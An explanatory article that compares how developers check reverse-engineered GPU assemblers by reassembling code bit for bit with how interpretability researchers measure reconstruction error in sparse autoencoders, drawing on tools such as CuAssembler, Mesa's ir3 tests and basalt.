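# Reassembly tests for reverse-engineered assemblers and reconstruction loss for sparse autoencoders

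## What an assembler and a sparse autoencoder each translate

An assembler is a program that turns instructions written as text into the bits a processor executes, and a disassembler turns those bits back into text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal numbers of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in interpretability, the effort to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

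People in both fields sometimes have a working system but no description of how it organises information internally, so they write their own. To check whether their description is right, they translate an object into the new form and back, then compare the result with the original.

### Machine code and its encoding

Machine code is a string of bits divided into instructions. Each instruction specifies an operation and the places that hold its inputs and result. These places are mostly registers, which are small numbered storage cells inside a processor. The instruction encoding is the rule that maps an instruction written as text to its bits.

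NVIDIA's manual for its disassemblers, *CUDA Binary Utilities*, contains a listing that shows the text of each instruction beside its bits. One line, for the Volta generation of graphics processors (GPUs), reads `IADD3 R9, R2, R5, RZ`. This instruction adds registers 2 and 5 and a register that always holds zero, and puts the sum in register 9. Its bits fill two 64-bit numbers, the first of which is `0x0000000502097210` in hexadecimal. The three register numbers appear in that number as the pairs of digits 09, 02 and 05, reading from right to left after the final `7210`.

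The `7210` also has parts. *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026), a study of translating NVIDIA machine code for security analysis, describes the 128-bit instruction of Turing, the generation after Volta. Four bits give a condition for running the instruction, twelve give the operation, 80 hold the operands, 24 control scheduling and eight are unused. On that layout, the 7 means "always run" and 210 is the code for the addition. NVIDIA's Volta listing fits this reading, because the only line with the condition "never run" has an `f` where all the others have a 7.

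On recent NVIDIA GPUs the compiler, not the hardware, decides how long to wait between one instruction and the next, and it writes the waiting times into the machine code as scheduling bits. The text column of NVIDIA's listing omits them, so the text does not determine all 128 bits, and converting it back to bits requires a notation for the rest. Hayes, Hua and colleagues built assemblers for four successive NVIDIA generations and, in *Decoding CUDA Binary* (2019), placed the scheduling values in the text next to each instruction.

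They had to build those assemblers because NVIDIA does not supply one. NVIDIA gives away its disassemblers, but Hayes and colleagues found no official tool for converting SASS, the text form of NVIDIA's machine code, into binary, which they attribute to closed specifications. NVIDIA's published instruction tables describe each operation briefly, such as "3-input Integer Addition" for `IADD3`. Wan and colleagues complain that this documentation omits instruction formats, the use of operands, possible side effects and the number of general-purpose registers. Avalos and Rogers also describe SASS as undocumented in *EoSS*, a paper conditionally accepted at the computer architecture conference ASPLOS.

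NVIDIA instead documents PTX, an assembly language for a virtual processor. A program called ptxas translates PTX into machine code for a particular GPU. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* calls ptxas an assembler but adds that it behaves more like a compiler. Someone who writes PTX therefore doesn't choose the machine instructions that will run.

This arrangement has a practical use. In older documentation, NVIDIA listed a stable instruction set across GPU generations among the goals of PTX, and the instruction sets beneath PTX do change. Partway through the Kepler generation, for example, NVIDIA raised the number of registers available to a thread from 64 to 256. Register numbers then needed eight bits instead of six, and Hayes and colleagues found that every instruction had a new encoding, though the assembly text looked much the same. Machine code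 compiled for one major version of the hardware does not run on the next, but the driver can translate PTX for a GPU that did not exist when the programmer wrote it.

A public SASS assembler would encourage people to write short-lived code, and it would commit NVIDIA to supporting an encoding it wants to be free to change. A disassembler has neither drawback, and programmers need one to tune their code. This motive is inferred, since the PTX article explains why PTX exists but does not discuss the lack of a public assembler.

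Outsiders are left to infer the encoding, largely by changing bits and observing how the disassembler's text changes.

### Activations, features and the SAE

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes for one token at one layer. It typically has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single position in the vector seldom corresponds to anything a person could name.

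One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but when *n* is large it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present in any one token, a network could give each concept its own direction despite the slight overlaps. An activation would then be the sum of a few directions from a long list, and a researcher who recovered the list could interpret the activation. SAEs are used to look for such a list, on the assumption that one exists.

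An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation **x** of *n* numbers and computes a code **f** of *m* numbers, where *m* is usually much larger than *n*. The decoder turns the code back into a vector of the original length. In the notation of Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, lightly simplified, the encoder is:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

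Here ReLU is a function that replaces every negative number by zero. The decoder has no such step and only multiplies and adds:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}$$

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of **f** is how strongly that direction is active. A direction and its strength on an input make up a feature. The vector **b** is a constant offset. The difference between **x** and its rebuilt version **x̂** is the reconstruction error.

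Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small over millions of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. A common variant, TopK, replaces the penalty with an encoder that keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero. In both versions the code is sparse, meaning that few features are active on any one token. The average number of active features per token is called L0.

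Dividing all the strengths by ten and multiplying the dictionary directions by ten reduces the penalty to a tenth without changing the reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung explain that SAE developers prevent this either by holding each direction to length one or by weighting each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

To see what the objective favours, suppose the activation is (3.1, 3.9), the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and λ is 0.1.

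- With (1, 0) at strength 3.1 and (0, 1) at strength 3.9, the reconstruction is exact. The penalty is 0.1 × 7.0, so the loss is 0.70.
- With (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5, the reconstruction is (3, 4). The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.50, so the loss is 0.52.

The inexact version has the lower loss. The exact one is also useless as an explanation, since it just repeats the two numbers of the activation. SAE developers therefore accept some reconstruction error on purpose to get a code with few active parts. The penalty also adds error by making the active features too weak, which is called feature shrinkage. In the invented case, a strength of 4.98 for (0.6, 0.8) fits the activation best, but a strength of 4.93 minimises the loss.

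### The two round trips side by side

| | Assembler and disassembler | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The bits of a program | An activation |
| Translated form | Instruction text | Feature strengths, most of them zero |
| Way out | Disassembler | Encoder |
| Way back | Assembler | Decoder |
| Origin of the two halves | The vendor writes the disassembler, outsiders write the assembler | One training run produces both |
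| Intended result | The same bits | A nearby vector |

The row on the origin of the two halves matters because an outside party fixes the meaning of the assembler's text but not of the SAE's code. People outside NVIDIA who write an assembler for its GPUs start from text produced by someone else's program, so they cannot make their job easier by redefining what `IADD3` means. An SAE's encoder and decoder are trained together, and the code between them only has to be sparse and decode well.

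The two groups also start with very different knowledge. A reverse engineer knows that each instruction has a fixed length, 128 bits on current NVIDIA hardware, and that engineers designed the format, so a correct answer exists. The number of instructions is finite and not very large. Avalos and Rogers report between 443 and 1,239 executable instruction classes for each of seven NVIDIA architectures. The reverse engineer also takes the output of the vendor's own compiler or disassembler as correct, so the right bits are available for any instruction that NVIDIA's compiler emits.

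The format of an activation came from training rather than from a designer, and no one has a list of the features it contains, knows how many there are, or can be sure that a list of features is the right kind of description. Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary because nothing in an activation determines it. Brzozowski and Chung, for example, trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on the same layers of the same two models. An SAE researcher can compare the SAE's output only with the activation itself.

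An activation is also, for mathematical purposes, a continuous quantity. A computer stores each of its numbers in finitely many bits, so a researcher could compare an activation with its reconstruction bit by bit. But the two would almost never match exactly, and the researcher would learn very little, because the test treats an error in the seventh decimal place the same as a reconstruction that points in the wrong direction. Such a strict test makes sense for machine code, where one wrong bit can change register 5 to register 4.

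### Three standards of agreement

Two objects are bit-identical if every bit is equal. For example, *basalt*, an open-source assembler for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, has by the project's own count reproduced 59,693 of 59,760 compiler-generated instructions bit for bit, and it rejects the other 67.

Two objects are behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same outputs on the inputs considered, even if they differ internally. For example, *basalt* can discard the compiler's scheduling bits and compute new ones. In the project's tests, all 439 comparable GPU programs still gave the same output bytes on eight inputs after this change. The tests don't establish that the outputs would match on other inputs.

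The remaining standard is closeness on average, which is the one SAE researchers ordinarily use. A typical measure is explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_k \|\mathbf{x}_k - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_k\|^2}{\sum_k \|\mathbf{x}_k - \boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}$$

Here **μ** is the mean activation and the sums run over many tokens. An SAE with an explained variance of 0.9 has one tenth the squared error of always guessing the mean. Researchers also put the reconstruction back into the running model and measure how much worse the model's next-token predictions become, again averaged over many tokens.

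Bit-identity is the strictest of these standards. Two bit-identical programs behave the same way on the same machine with the same inputs, but programs with different bits can also behave the same way. Closeness on average guarantees neither identical bits nor identical behavior. Suppose a thousand activations all lie equally far from their mean, and an SAE reconstructs 999 of them perfectly but replaces the last with the mean. Its explained variance is 0.999. If the last activation came from the one input on which the model does something unusual, the score would barely reflect its loss.

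An SAE researcher cannot simply adopt the assembler writer's standard, but the usual substitute is much weaker. The question is whether interpretability has, needs or can have a test of functional equivalence comparable to reassembly. One answer is that it already has one, because putting the reconstruction back into the model and measuring the loss checks the model's behavior, not just how closely the reconstruction matches its activations. Another is that average loss is too lenient, and an explanation should match the model under stricter conditions before anyone relies on it. A third is that equivalence is the wrong goal, and researchers should judge a feature dictionary by whether it helps them do something they otherwise could not.

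## How a reverse-engineered assembler is checked by reassembling code

To test an unofficial assembler, a developer disassembles a program built with the vendor's compiler, runs the resulting text through the new assembler and compares the output with the original bytes. The developer doesn't have to run the program, know what it computes or choose an error tolerance. A mismatch is also easy to locate because each instruction fills a word, a group of bits of known length. A wrong bit therefore belongs to one instruction and usually to one field within it.

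### Earlier decoders

Tools that work out instruction encodings automatically predate NVIDIA's current machine code. In *Derive*, a 2000 workshop paper, Engler and Hsieh complained that people who write disassemblers and similar tools must specify thousands of details of instruction layout by hand. Their tool, DERIVE, gives an existing assembler many variations of an instruction and analyses the resulting machine code. In the full account, *Reverse Engineering Instruction Encodings* (2001), Hsieh, Engler and Back reported that DERIVE worked out the encodings for all of the MIPS, SPARC, Alpha and PowerPC instruction sets and almost all of ARM and x86. They then used its output to rewrite the part of a Java compiler that emits machine code.

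DERIVE needs an assembler to experiment on, but NVIDIA releases only disassemblers. People who wanted to decode NVIDIA's chips therefore had to feed bits to a disassembler and read the text it produced. decuda, an unofficial NVIDIA disassembler from 2009 or earlier, has included an assembler since version 0.4.0. Hou, Lai and Mikushin wrote asfermi, an assembler for the Fermi generation, in 2011, and Gray wrote maxas for the Maxwell generation in 2014. Asfermi and maxas each handled only one generation, and NVIDIA usually changes the encoding with every new one. Intel later came to own the maxas repository and has stopped maintaining it.

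Hayes and colleagues wanted a method that did not start from scratch each time. Their program infers an encoding from examples and then writes the assembler.

### Finding the bits that hold an operand

The examples came from 31 GPU programs, some from NVIDIA's code samples and the rest from Rodinia, a collection of benchmarks. Hayes and colleagues compiled these programs with NVIDIA's compiler and ran cuobjdump on the results. According to NVIDIA, this tool extracts the assembly code of each kernel (a function that runs on the GPU) in a file. On the chips they decoded, each compiled instruction is 64 bits long, and cuobjdump prints its text next to those bits.

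The ISA Analyzer, the program that analyzes these pairs, first splits the text into opcodes, operands and modifiers. The opcode is the name of the operation, and the operands are the registers or numbers it works on. A modifier is a suffix that changes what the operation does, such as `.AND`, `.OR` or `.XOR` on an instruction that combines logical values. Two instructions with the same name count as separate operations if their operands have different types. For example, `IADD` has one encoding for adding two registers and another for adding a fixed number to a register.

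Hayes and colleagues illustrate the search for an operand with `FFMA`, an instruction that multiplies two floating-point numbers and adds a third. In one example its first operand is register 9, which is 1001 in binary. The analyser looks for every place in the word where 1001 occurs and records the longest run of bits from that place that still reads as 9. A run can be longer than four bits because zeros at its upper end do not change its value. In the next example the first operand is register 5, or 101, and the analyser checks how much of each recorded run now reads as 5. Counting bits from 0 at the low end of the word, the results are:

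| Run starts at | Bits that read as 9 in the first example | Bits that read as 5 in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Bit 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Bit 59 | 4 | 0 |

The second example eliminates the matches at bits 19 and 59, which were coincidences. It also shortens the run at bit 2 from ten bits to eight, because bit 10 is a 1 in this example and nine bits would read as 261 instead of 5. This leaves bits 2 to 9, which is correct because register numbers in this encoding take eight bits.

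Two examples were enough here partly by luck. If bit 10 had been 0 both times, the analyser would have kept a field that was too wide, and an assembler that used this field could have overwritten part of another operand. The analyser starts from the broadest interpretation and narrows it only when an example contradicts it, so it needs examples that differ in the bits that reveal when a field is too wide.

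Some operands are harder to analyse because the number in the text differs from the number in the bits. The text of a branch instruction usually gives an absolute address, while its bits hold the distance from the current instruction. Floating-point constants can also lose their lowest bits, because some instructions have only 19 bits to store a 64-bit number. The analyser therefore searches for several possible interpretations of each value.

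### Making new examples by flipping bits

The shortage of examples is worse for modifiers. When the analyser first encounters a modifier on a given operation, it records all 64 bits of that instruction as belonging to the modifier. It then removes the bits that vary in later examples with the same modifier. In Hayes and colleagues' published pseudocode, the generated assembler writes an instruction's operands first and its modifiers afterwards. If the analyser had only one example of a modifier, the assembler would overwrite the operands it had just written and produce a copy of that example, including its registers.

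Ordinary programs may contain only one instance of a rare modifier, and a small program may never use register 137. Hayes and colleagues therefore made extra examples by inverting one bit of a known instruction, writing the altered instruction into an executable file and running cuobjdump on the file again. Since the two instructions differ in only one bit, that bit must cause any change in cuobjdump's output.

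In the `FFMA` case, inverting bit 9 of the first example would change register 9 to register 137, because that bit adds 128 to the field's value. Inverting bit 10 would leave register 9 unchanged in the text, which would rule out a nine-bit field, since a field that wide would give register 265. Each flip that leaves a modifier in the text also removes that bit from the modifier's record.

Sometimes a flipped bit turns the instruction into a different operation. The program then flips the bits of the new operation, and repeats this until the results stop changing. But cuobjdump may crash without printing anything on an unexpected instruction, so Hayes and colleagues left most of the opcode bits unflipped. Disassembling the altered instructions one at a time would have avoided the problem and might have found more operations. The team judged this unnecessary because the faster method had already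 produced an assembler that could reproduce every program they had tried.

The technique has changed little since. *basalt* applies it to Blackwell's 128-bit instructions, using a newer NVIDIA disassembler that accepts bare instruction words, so they don't have to be embedded in an executable. In `IADD R5, R5, 0x2a`, flipping bit 16 changes the destination to register 4, and flipping bit 17 changes it to register 7, so these are the two lowest bits of the destination field, which occupies bits 16 to 23. Bits 24 to 31 hold the source register, bit 72 negates it, and bits 32 to 63 hold the constant. The disassembler rejects 11 of the flipped words as invalid. Another 36 flips don't change the disassembled text, but this doesn't show whether the processor also ignores those bits.

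### Reassembling the benchmarks

A generator turns Hayes and colleagues' table of encodings into C++ source code for an assembler. The assembler has a separate block of code for each operation, and this block fills in the opcode, operands and modifiers. A last step sets the condition under which the instruction runs. The assembler prints an error if the text contains a modifier it does not recognise.

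The reassembly test also covers scheduling information. On the first Kepler GPUs, one word in eight holds scheduling data instead of an instruction. It contains seven eight-bit values that control the waiting times after the next seven instructions, with a fixed 7 in the four lowest bits and a fixed 2 in the four highest. cuobjdump prints the whole word as a single hexadecimal number. Hayes and colleagues move the seven values into the text beside the instructions, so their assembler has to pack them into one word again. A byte comparison would reveal a packing mistake just as it would reveal a wrong register.

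Their published workflow ends by assembling the code back into the benchmarks and checking that the benchmarks have not changed. A script runs the whole process, from extracting the kernels to this check, in seconds or minutes. For the later Kepler encoding, the script compiles the generated assembler and tests it on every benchmark built for those chips.

This is good evidence that the decoded rules are consistent. One rule for `FFMA` has to reproduce every `FFMA` in the collection, whatever registers it uses, and a misplaced field would soon produce a wrong bit. However, the script tests the assembler on the same executables that the analyser derived the encoding from. Other programs might contain operations or modifiers that none of the 31 benchmarks use. Hayes and colleagues do not report how often that happens or how many instructions they reassembled.

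### Solving for the encoding

*CuAssembler*, an open-source assembler for NVIDIA's Pascal, Volta, Turing and Ampere GPU generations, uses algebra to find the fields instead of searching for matching runs. Its repository dates from June 2019, according to its page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

The method treats an instruction's whole word as one large integer. A number in a field that starts at bit *s* contributes its value times 2 to the power *s*. The first register of `FFMA` in the example above starts at bit 2, so it contributes four times its number, and changing register 9 to register 5 lowers the word by 16. The opcode contributes a fixed amount, and a modifier contributes a fixed amount whenever it is present. The complete word is the sum:

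$$c = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here the *v* are the values read from the text, with a 1 for the opcode and for each modifier present, and the *w* are unknown weights. *CuAssembler* groups instructions by a key made of the name and the operand types, such as `FFMA_R_R_R_R` for an `FFMA` with four registers. For each key, it puts the values from many examples in the rows of a matrix *V* and solves *V* **w** = **c** for the weights.

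An invented eight-bit instruction shows how few examples this can take:

- `ADD R1, R2` has the word 71.
- `ADD R2, R2` has the word 75.
- `ADD R1, R3` has the word 103.

Raising the first register number by one adds 4 to the word, so its field starts at bit 2. Raising the second by one adds 32, so its field starts at bit 5. Subtracting 1 × 4 and 2 × 32 from 71 leaves 3 for the opcode. With these three numbers, we can predict the word for any other pair of registers, including pairs that appear in no example.

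The arithmetic has to be exact, so *CuAssembler* uses a mathematics library that handles integers and fractions of any size. Ordinary floating-point numbers keep only about 53 significant bits, and rounding a 128-bit word to fit would destroy its low-order fields.

It also computes the null space of *V*, which is the set of all changes to the weights that leave the encoding of every example the same. Suppose every example under some key has the same modifier. Then we can't tell how much of the fixed contribution comes from the opcode and how much from the modifier. Adding 10 to the opcode's weight and subtracting 10 from the modifier's would still give the right word for every example. A new instruction with the modifier would still have a definite encoding, because the two changes cancel, but an instruction without it would not.

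The algebra works directly only when a value's contribution is proportional to the value, which fails if the hardware splits a number between two separate parts of the word. The weights also show where a field starts but not where it ends, so with the equations alone, a register number that is too large would spill into the next field. Building a usable set of encodings from scratch is slow and requires inputs that cover all the common instructions, so *CuAssembler* comes with a prepared set, which may be incomplete according to its documentation.

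Algebra cannot recover information that the disassembled text omits. On Ampere, NVIDIA's disassembler can print a memory load as `LDG.E R8, [R2.64]` even though the instruction also refers to a register, UR4, that holds a caching policy. The same text could stand for a load that uses another policy register, so an assembler cannot determine which bits to write. Setting bit 102 of the instruction makes the disassembler print the register. *CuAssembler* sets that bit before it disassembles a program, so the reassembled code should be compared with the modified program, not with the file the compiler wrote.

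### A bitwise test in a graphics driver

Developers can also run reassembly as a routine test whenever they change their code. A change log from Mesa (2021), an open-source collection of graphics drivers, includes such a test for Qualcomm GPUs, written by Rob Clark. In *freedreno/ir3*, his request to add these changes, Clark explained that he was about to write a new instruction encoder and first wanted a way to test it.

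The test disassembles instruction words and runs the resulting text through the assembler. Clark wrote that this should in theory "get a bitwise match" with the original words. Many of those words came from recordings of Qualcomm's driver running a graphics test suite, so the vendor's software supplies the correct bits, as NVIDIA's compiler does in the other projects.

Clark handled several mismatches that seemed harmless in different ways. The existing encoder set a conversion bit that the hardware appeared to ignore for certain destinations, so he changed the encoder to match the recorded word. For the load instruction `ldib`, Qualcomm's driver seemed to set one bit at random, and the planned specification marks that bit as "don't care". Another load, `ldc`, came out slightly different from the recorded word. Clark believed the differing bits did not matter, so he replaced the recorded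 value in the test and added a note.

The last of these decisions weakens the test a little. A byte comparison reports every difference, including those with no effect, so the developer has to decide which ones to excuse. Deciding well requires some knowledge of what the hardware does with the bits, which the comparison doesn't provide. Still, each exception in Mesa concerns specific bits of a specific instruction, and another developer can read the note and challenge it.

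Clark also marked the instructions that the assembler could not yet handle. The test fails if an unmarked instruction stops working. It also fails if a marked one starts working, so that developers remember to remove the mark. An incomplete assembler can therefore have a strict test, because the list of gaps is explicit and changes only when someone edits it.

The new encoder became part of a system in which developers describe the instruction set once, in XML, a structured text format, and a tool generates both the assembler and the disassembler. Each instruction has a pattern that sets each bit to 0, 1, or either, according to Mesa's *ISASPEC* documentation. The pattern for `absneg.f`, for example, requires 010 in the top three bits and 000110 in bits 53 to 58. The bits that would describe a second source register can be 0 or 1, since the instruction has only one source.

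The tool checks that no string of bits has more than one valid reading. If x stands for a free bit, the three-bit patterns 0x1 and 01x would fail because both match 011. Two patterns are safe together if, in at least one position, one requires a 0 and the other a 1. Comparing patterns can therefore rule out ambiguity for all 2⁶⁴ possible words without listing them, whereas a round trip checks only the words someone has collected.

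But an unambiguous description can still be wrong. If it swapped two source registers, the generated assembler and disassembler would share the error, so the round trip would not reveal it. The free bits can help reveal gaps in the description. According to Mesa, the disassembler can flag a 1 where developers do not expect one, which may indicate an instruction they have not yet identified.

### Why coverage and correctness are separate

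*basalt* gives fuller counts than any of these earlier projects. It targets sm_120, the instruction set of NVIDIA's consumer Blackwell GPUs. Its developer, Sunny Patel, released version 1.0.0 in August 2026. Patel first compared its output with instructions from a corpus of test programs compiled at four optimisation levels. He then ran it on code from libraries that NVIDIA ships, all of it new to the assembler.

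| | Test corpus | NVIDIA's libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 59,760 | 5,237,448 |
| Reproduced exactly | 59,693 | 4,585,336 |
| Rejected | 67 | 652,112 |
| Assembled to the wrong bits | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage | 99.9% | 87.5% |

These are one developer's own figures, and no one has independently reviewed them. Others could repeat the count, because Patel has published the scripts that produce the figures and the assembly tests do not require a GPU.

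Coverage is the share of instructions that the assembler can encode. Correctness is the share of encoded instructions that match the compiler's bits, and here it is 100% in both columns. If Patel had reported only that 87.5% of library instructions matched, readers could not have distinguished this assembler from one that encodes everything but gets one instruction in eight wrong.

The two assemblers would be very different to use. When *basalt* rejects an instruction, it names the field it could not place, so the programmer knows before running the program that something is missing. A wrong word goes into the program without an error, and it may even disassemble to the right text. Patel could raise coverage to 100% by having the assembler guess, but that would make its output less correct. He has instead set the project's automated tests to allow no wrong words, while coverage can rise as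 he decodes more fields.

Correctness would be just as misleading without coverage, because an assembler that could encode only one instruction and rejected all the others would be 100% correct.

The drop from 99.9% to 87.5% shows how much a test on familiar code can miss. *basalt* had learned its encodings from a corpus much like the one in the first column, and the libraries used instructions in ways the corpus did not. When first run on outside code, the assembler also crashed on an instruction that used a register to index a table where its records had only a number. Patel has since fixed the crash. Hayes and colleagues tested only on programs their analyser had already analysed, so their success is closer to the result in the first column than to the one in the second.

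Both columns count every occurrence of an instruction, so common instructions dominate the totals. The database behind *basalt* contains 345 instruction forms, with an average of more than 13,000 exact library matches per form. Many of those matches repeat the same check with different registers. The absence of errors is strong evidence about the forms that NVIDIA's libraries use often, but much weaker for a form that appears twice.

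An ordinary SAE returns a reconstruction for every activation, even one that contains something its dictionary has no direction for, so it has no equivalent of a rejected instruction. A researcher could set a limit on the error and count any activation above it as not covered. But the limit would be the researcher's choice, and reconstructions with errors below it would still be only approximately right.

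## What a successful reassembly leaves unproven

Patel found no wrong words when *basalt* reassembled millions of instructions from NVIDIA's libraries, so the assembler reproduces the compiler's bits wherever it accepts the text. This doesn't show that the text explains the program, or that someone can edit the text and get a working program back. Developers need other tests for that, most of which involve running or changing the code.

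### Starting from bits and starting from text

A round trip can start at either end. Let *D* be the disassembler, *A* the assembler, *w* the bits of an instruction and *t* its text. A bits-first test checks that

$$A(D(w)) = w$$

and a text-first test checks that

$$D(A(t)) = t$$

The bits-first test is stricter than the text-first test. An assembler that passes it for some word also passes the text-first test for that word's text, because disassembling the same bits gives the same text. The reverse doesn't hold, because a disassembler can print the same text *t* for two different words. If the assembler always produces the first word from *t*, it passes the text-first test but fails the bits-first test on the second word.

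Different instruction words often disassemble to the same text. When Patel flipped the bits of the word for `IADD R5, R5, 0x2a` one at a time, 36 of the flips left the text unchanged. At least 37 words therefore have that text, and a text-first test would accept any of them.

Developers still need the text-first test, because a bits-first test requires an instruction word from a trusted source. Someone writing an instruction that the compiler has never emitted has no such word. The `assemble` command in *basalt*, for example, encodes the user's text and checks the result by disassembling it.

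Patel lists eight kinds of error that got past this check during development. Three of them are:

- The assembler put a register number into an encoding meant for a constant. If the programmer asks to add the contents of register 7, the GPU adds the number 7 instead.
- The assembler wrote the integer 15 into a field that holds a 16-bit floating-point number. The correct bits for 15 in that format are `0x4B80`. The integer's bits, `0x000F`, stand for roughly 0.0000009.
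- Bit flipping had located only part of a field. The assembler builds a new instruction from a recorded example, so the rest of the field kept the example's value. If a four-bit field held 1100 and the assembler knew only its two lowest bits, writing a 1 would give 1101, which is 13.

According to Patel, all eight kinds of mistake produced words that disassembled to exactly the original text but computed something else. This is surprising for the first two, because a disassembler that decoded the field correctly should print a constant or a tiny fraction, and he does not explain in the list why it didn't. The list is more useful for knowing which mistakes to look for than for measuring how often a text comparison fails.

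*CuAssembler*'s problem with the cache-policy register on Ampere GPUs is easier to check, because its documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, prints the bits of two memory loads:

| Text | First 64 bits |
|---|---|
| `LDG.E R8, [R2.64]` | `0x0000000402087981` |
| `LDG.E R9, desc[UR6][R2.64+0x400]` | `0x0004000602097981` |

In each number, the pairs of digits to the left of `7981` give, from right to left, the destination (08 or 09), the register that holds the address (02) and the cache-policy register (04 or 06). The text of the second load names UR6, but the text of the first omits UR4. An assembler that wrote the wrong policy register into the first load would presumably still produce a word that disassembles to the right text.

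A bits-first test would reveal this mistake only if the test programs varied the hidden register. If every such load used UR4, an assembler that always wrote 04 would match every byte, but it would fail on the first program that used another register. *CuAssembler*'s documentation warns that some versions of NVIDIA's disassembler also omit certain modifiers and recommends trying a newer version.

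### Copying bits without decoding them

The bits-first test is easy to pass without understanding anything. A disassembler could print every word as a hexadecimal number, and an assembler could turn each number back into bits. Together they would reassemble every program for every processor perfectly, but the text would be useless as an explanation.

Real tools offer this as an option for individual instructions. A raw instruction is an undecoded bit pattern that a disassembly shows as a plain number. *ir3, isaspec*, a change to Mesa's tools for Qualcomm GPUs, added raw instructions to both the assembler and the disassembler, so developers can work on a program that contains an unknown instruction without first describing it. Hayes and colleagues use an invented opcode, `BINCODE`, for a similar purpose. When their program flips a bit in a known instruction, it has no text for the result yet,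 so it writes the new bits after `BINCODE`.

These are sensible uses, but they make a perfect round trip hard to interpret. A program with 1,000 instructions reassembles equally well whether the disassembler decoded all of them or decoded ten and left the rest raw. A developer who allows raw instructions should therefore report how many there are. SAE researchers use a similar device called an error node, which adds the reconstruction error back so that the combined model computes exactly what the original did.

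A disassembly can also leave some values raw. The tools from Hayes and colleagues unpack waiting times from Kepler's scheduling words, but they only copy each value from the bits to the text and back, so reassembly doesn't test how many cycles a value stands for. Their paper gives two different rules for this. For the first Kepler chips, it subtracts 15 from the value to get the minimum wait. A worked example for later Kepler chips subtracts 31, although the paper says the values have only moved by two bits. The value `0x2f` would mean 32 cycles under the first rule and 16 under the second.

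One of the rules is probably a mistake, but the reassembly test could not have revealed it because the assembler writes the same eight bits under either rule.

### Names and meanings

Even a fully decoded text can be wrong about what the instructions do. Suppose a team writes both an assembler and a disassembler, and confuses `FADD`, which adds two floating-point numbers, with `FMUL`, which multiplies them. The disassembler prints every addition as `FMUL`, and the assembler turns `FMUL` back into the bits for an addition. Every program reassembles exactly, but anyone who reads the text will mistake its additions for multiplications.

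The same is true of any one-to-one renaming *R* of the texts. If the disassembler applies *R* after decoding and the assembler undoes it before encoding, then

$$A(R^{-1}(R(D(w)))) = A(D(w)) = w$$

The renamed pair passes the bits-first test on exactly the same words as the original pair. Consistent encoding therefore can't establish meaning.

On NVIDIA GPUs, the vendor's disassembler determines the names, which rules out this mistake. It doesn't establish details that NVIDIA's documentation leaves out, such as the role of each operand.

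Wan and colleagues first guess these details from PTX, NVIDIA's documented virtual instruction set. The PTX instruction `mad` multiplies its first two inputs and adds the third, so `IMAD R0, R7, R0, R4` should multiply registers 7 and 0, add register 4 and store the result in register 0. They warn that a shared name doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, so they test each guess with cuda-gdb, NVIDIA's debugger. They pause a program just before the instruction, put chosen values into its source registers, run only that instruction and compare the destination register with their prediction.

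The test is informative only if the chosen register values give different results depending on which two are multiplied. If registers 7, 0 and 4 held 3, 5 and 2, the predicted result would be 17, and multiplying a different pair would give 11 or 13. If all three held 2, the result would always be 6. Some operands, such as the register that always holds zero, can't take a chosen value, so Wan and colleagues edit the instruction's bits to use an ordinary register instead.

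Correct rules for individual instructions do not guarantee a correct program. Wan and colleagues translated 11 GPU programs from machine code into LLVM IR, the intermediate language of a widely used compiler framework, and compiled the translations back into machine code. They then ran each result and a reference version compiled from the same source code, and compared the outputs, allowing small floating-point differences. Comparing bytes would not have tested correctness, because a compiler can choose different instructions for the same program. To test a program that replaces negative numbers with zero, for example, they can draw inputs at random between −20 and 20.

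All 11 translations compiled and could run on the GPU, and the programs use only about 40 kinds of instruction, all of which the translator supports. Yet only five produced the right outputs. The other six stopped with an illegal memory access, which Wan and colleagues tentatively attribute to faulty address calculations. All 11 would have passed a test that only checked whether the translations compile.

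### Comparing outputs on the GPU

Errors in scheduling bits are harder to notice than errors that crash the program. On consumer Blackwell GPUs, the hardware doesn't check whether an instruction with a fixed running time has finished before the next one reads its result. If the scheduling bits set too short a wait, the next instruction reads the register's old value and the program continues without an error message.

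Patel measured this on an instruction that needed the previous instruction's result:

| Wait written in the scheduling bits | Result | Cycles per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | 36.85 |
| 1 or 2 | Wrong | 4.88 |
| 3 | Wrong | 5.88 |
| 4 | Correct | 6.88 |

A wait of 0 is a special code that makes the GPU wait for all outstanding results, which is safe but slow. A programmer who read it as "no wait" would think a correct program was broken.

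*basalt*'s scheduler often computes different scheduling bits from the compiler's, so comparing the programs byte by byte cannot show whether its bits are right. Patel therefore runs both versions on a GPU and compares their outputs. The outputs matched for 439 programs. He excluded two others because they read the clock or an identifier that changes between runs, so even the compiler's version doesn't give the same output each time.

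Patel also wrote a checker to find waits that are too short, but he could not rely on it to test the scheduler. Both use the same records of instruction times and register use, so they share any mistakes there. For example, a 64-bit floating-point number takes up two neighbouring registers, but the instruction text names only the first. Neither the checker nor the scheduler accounted for the second register, and Patel discovered this only when the GPU returned wrong numbers.

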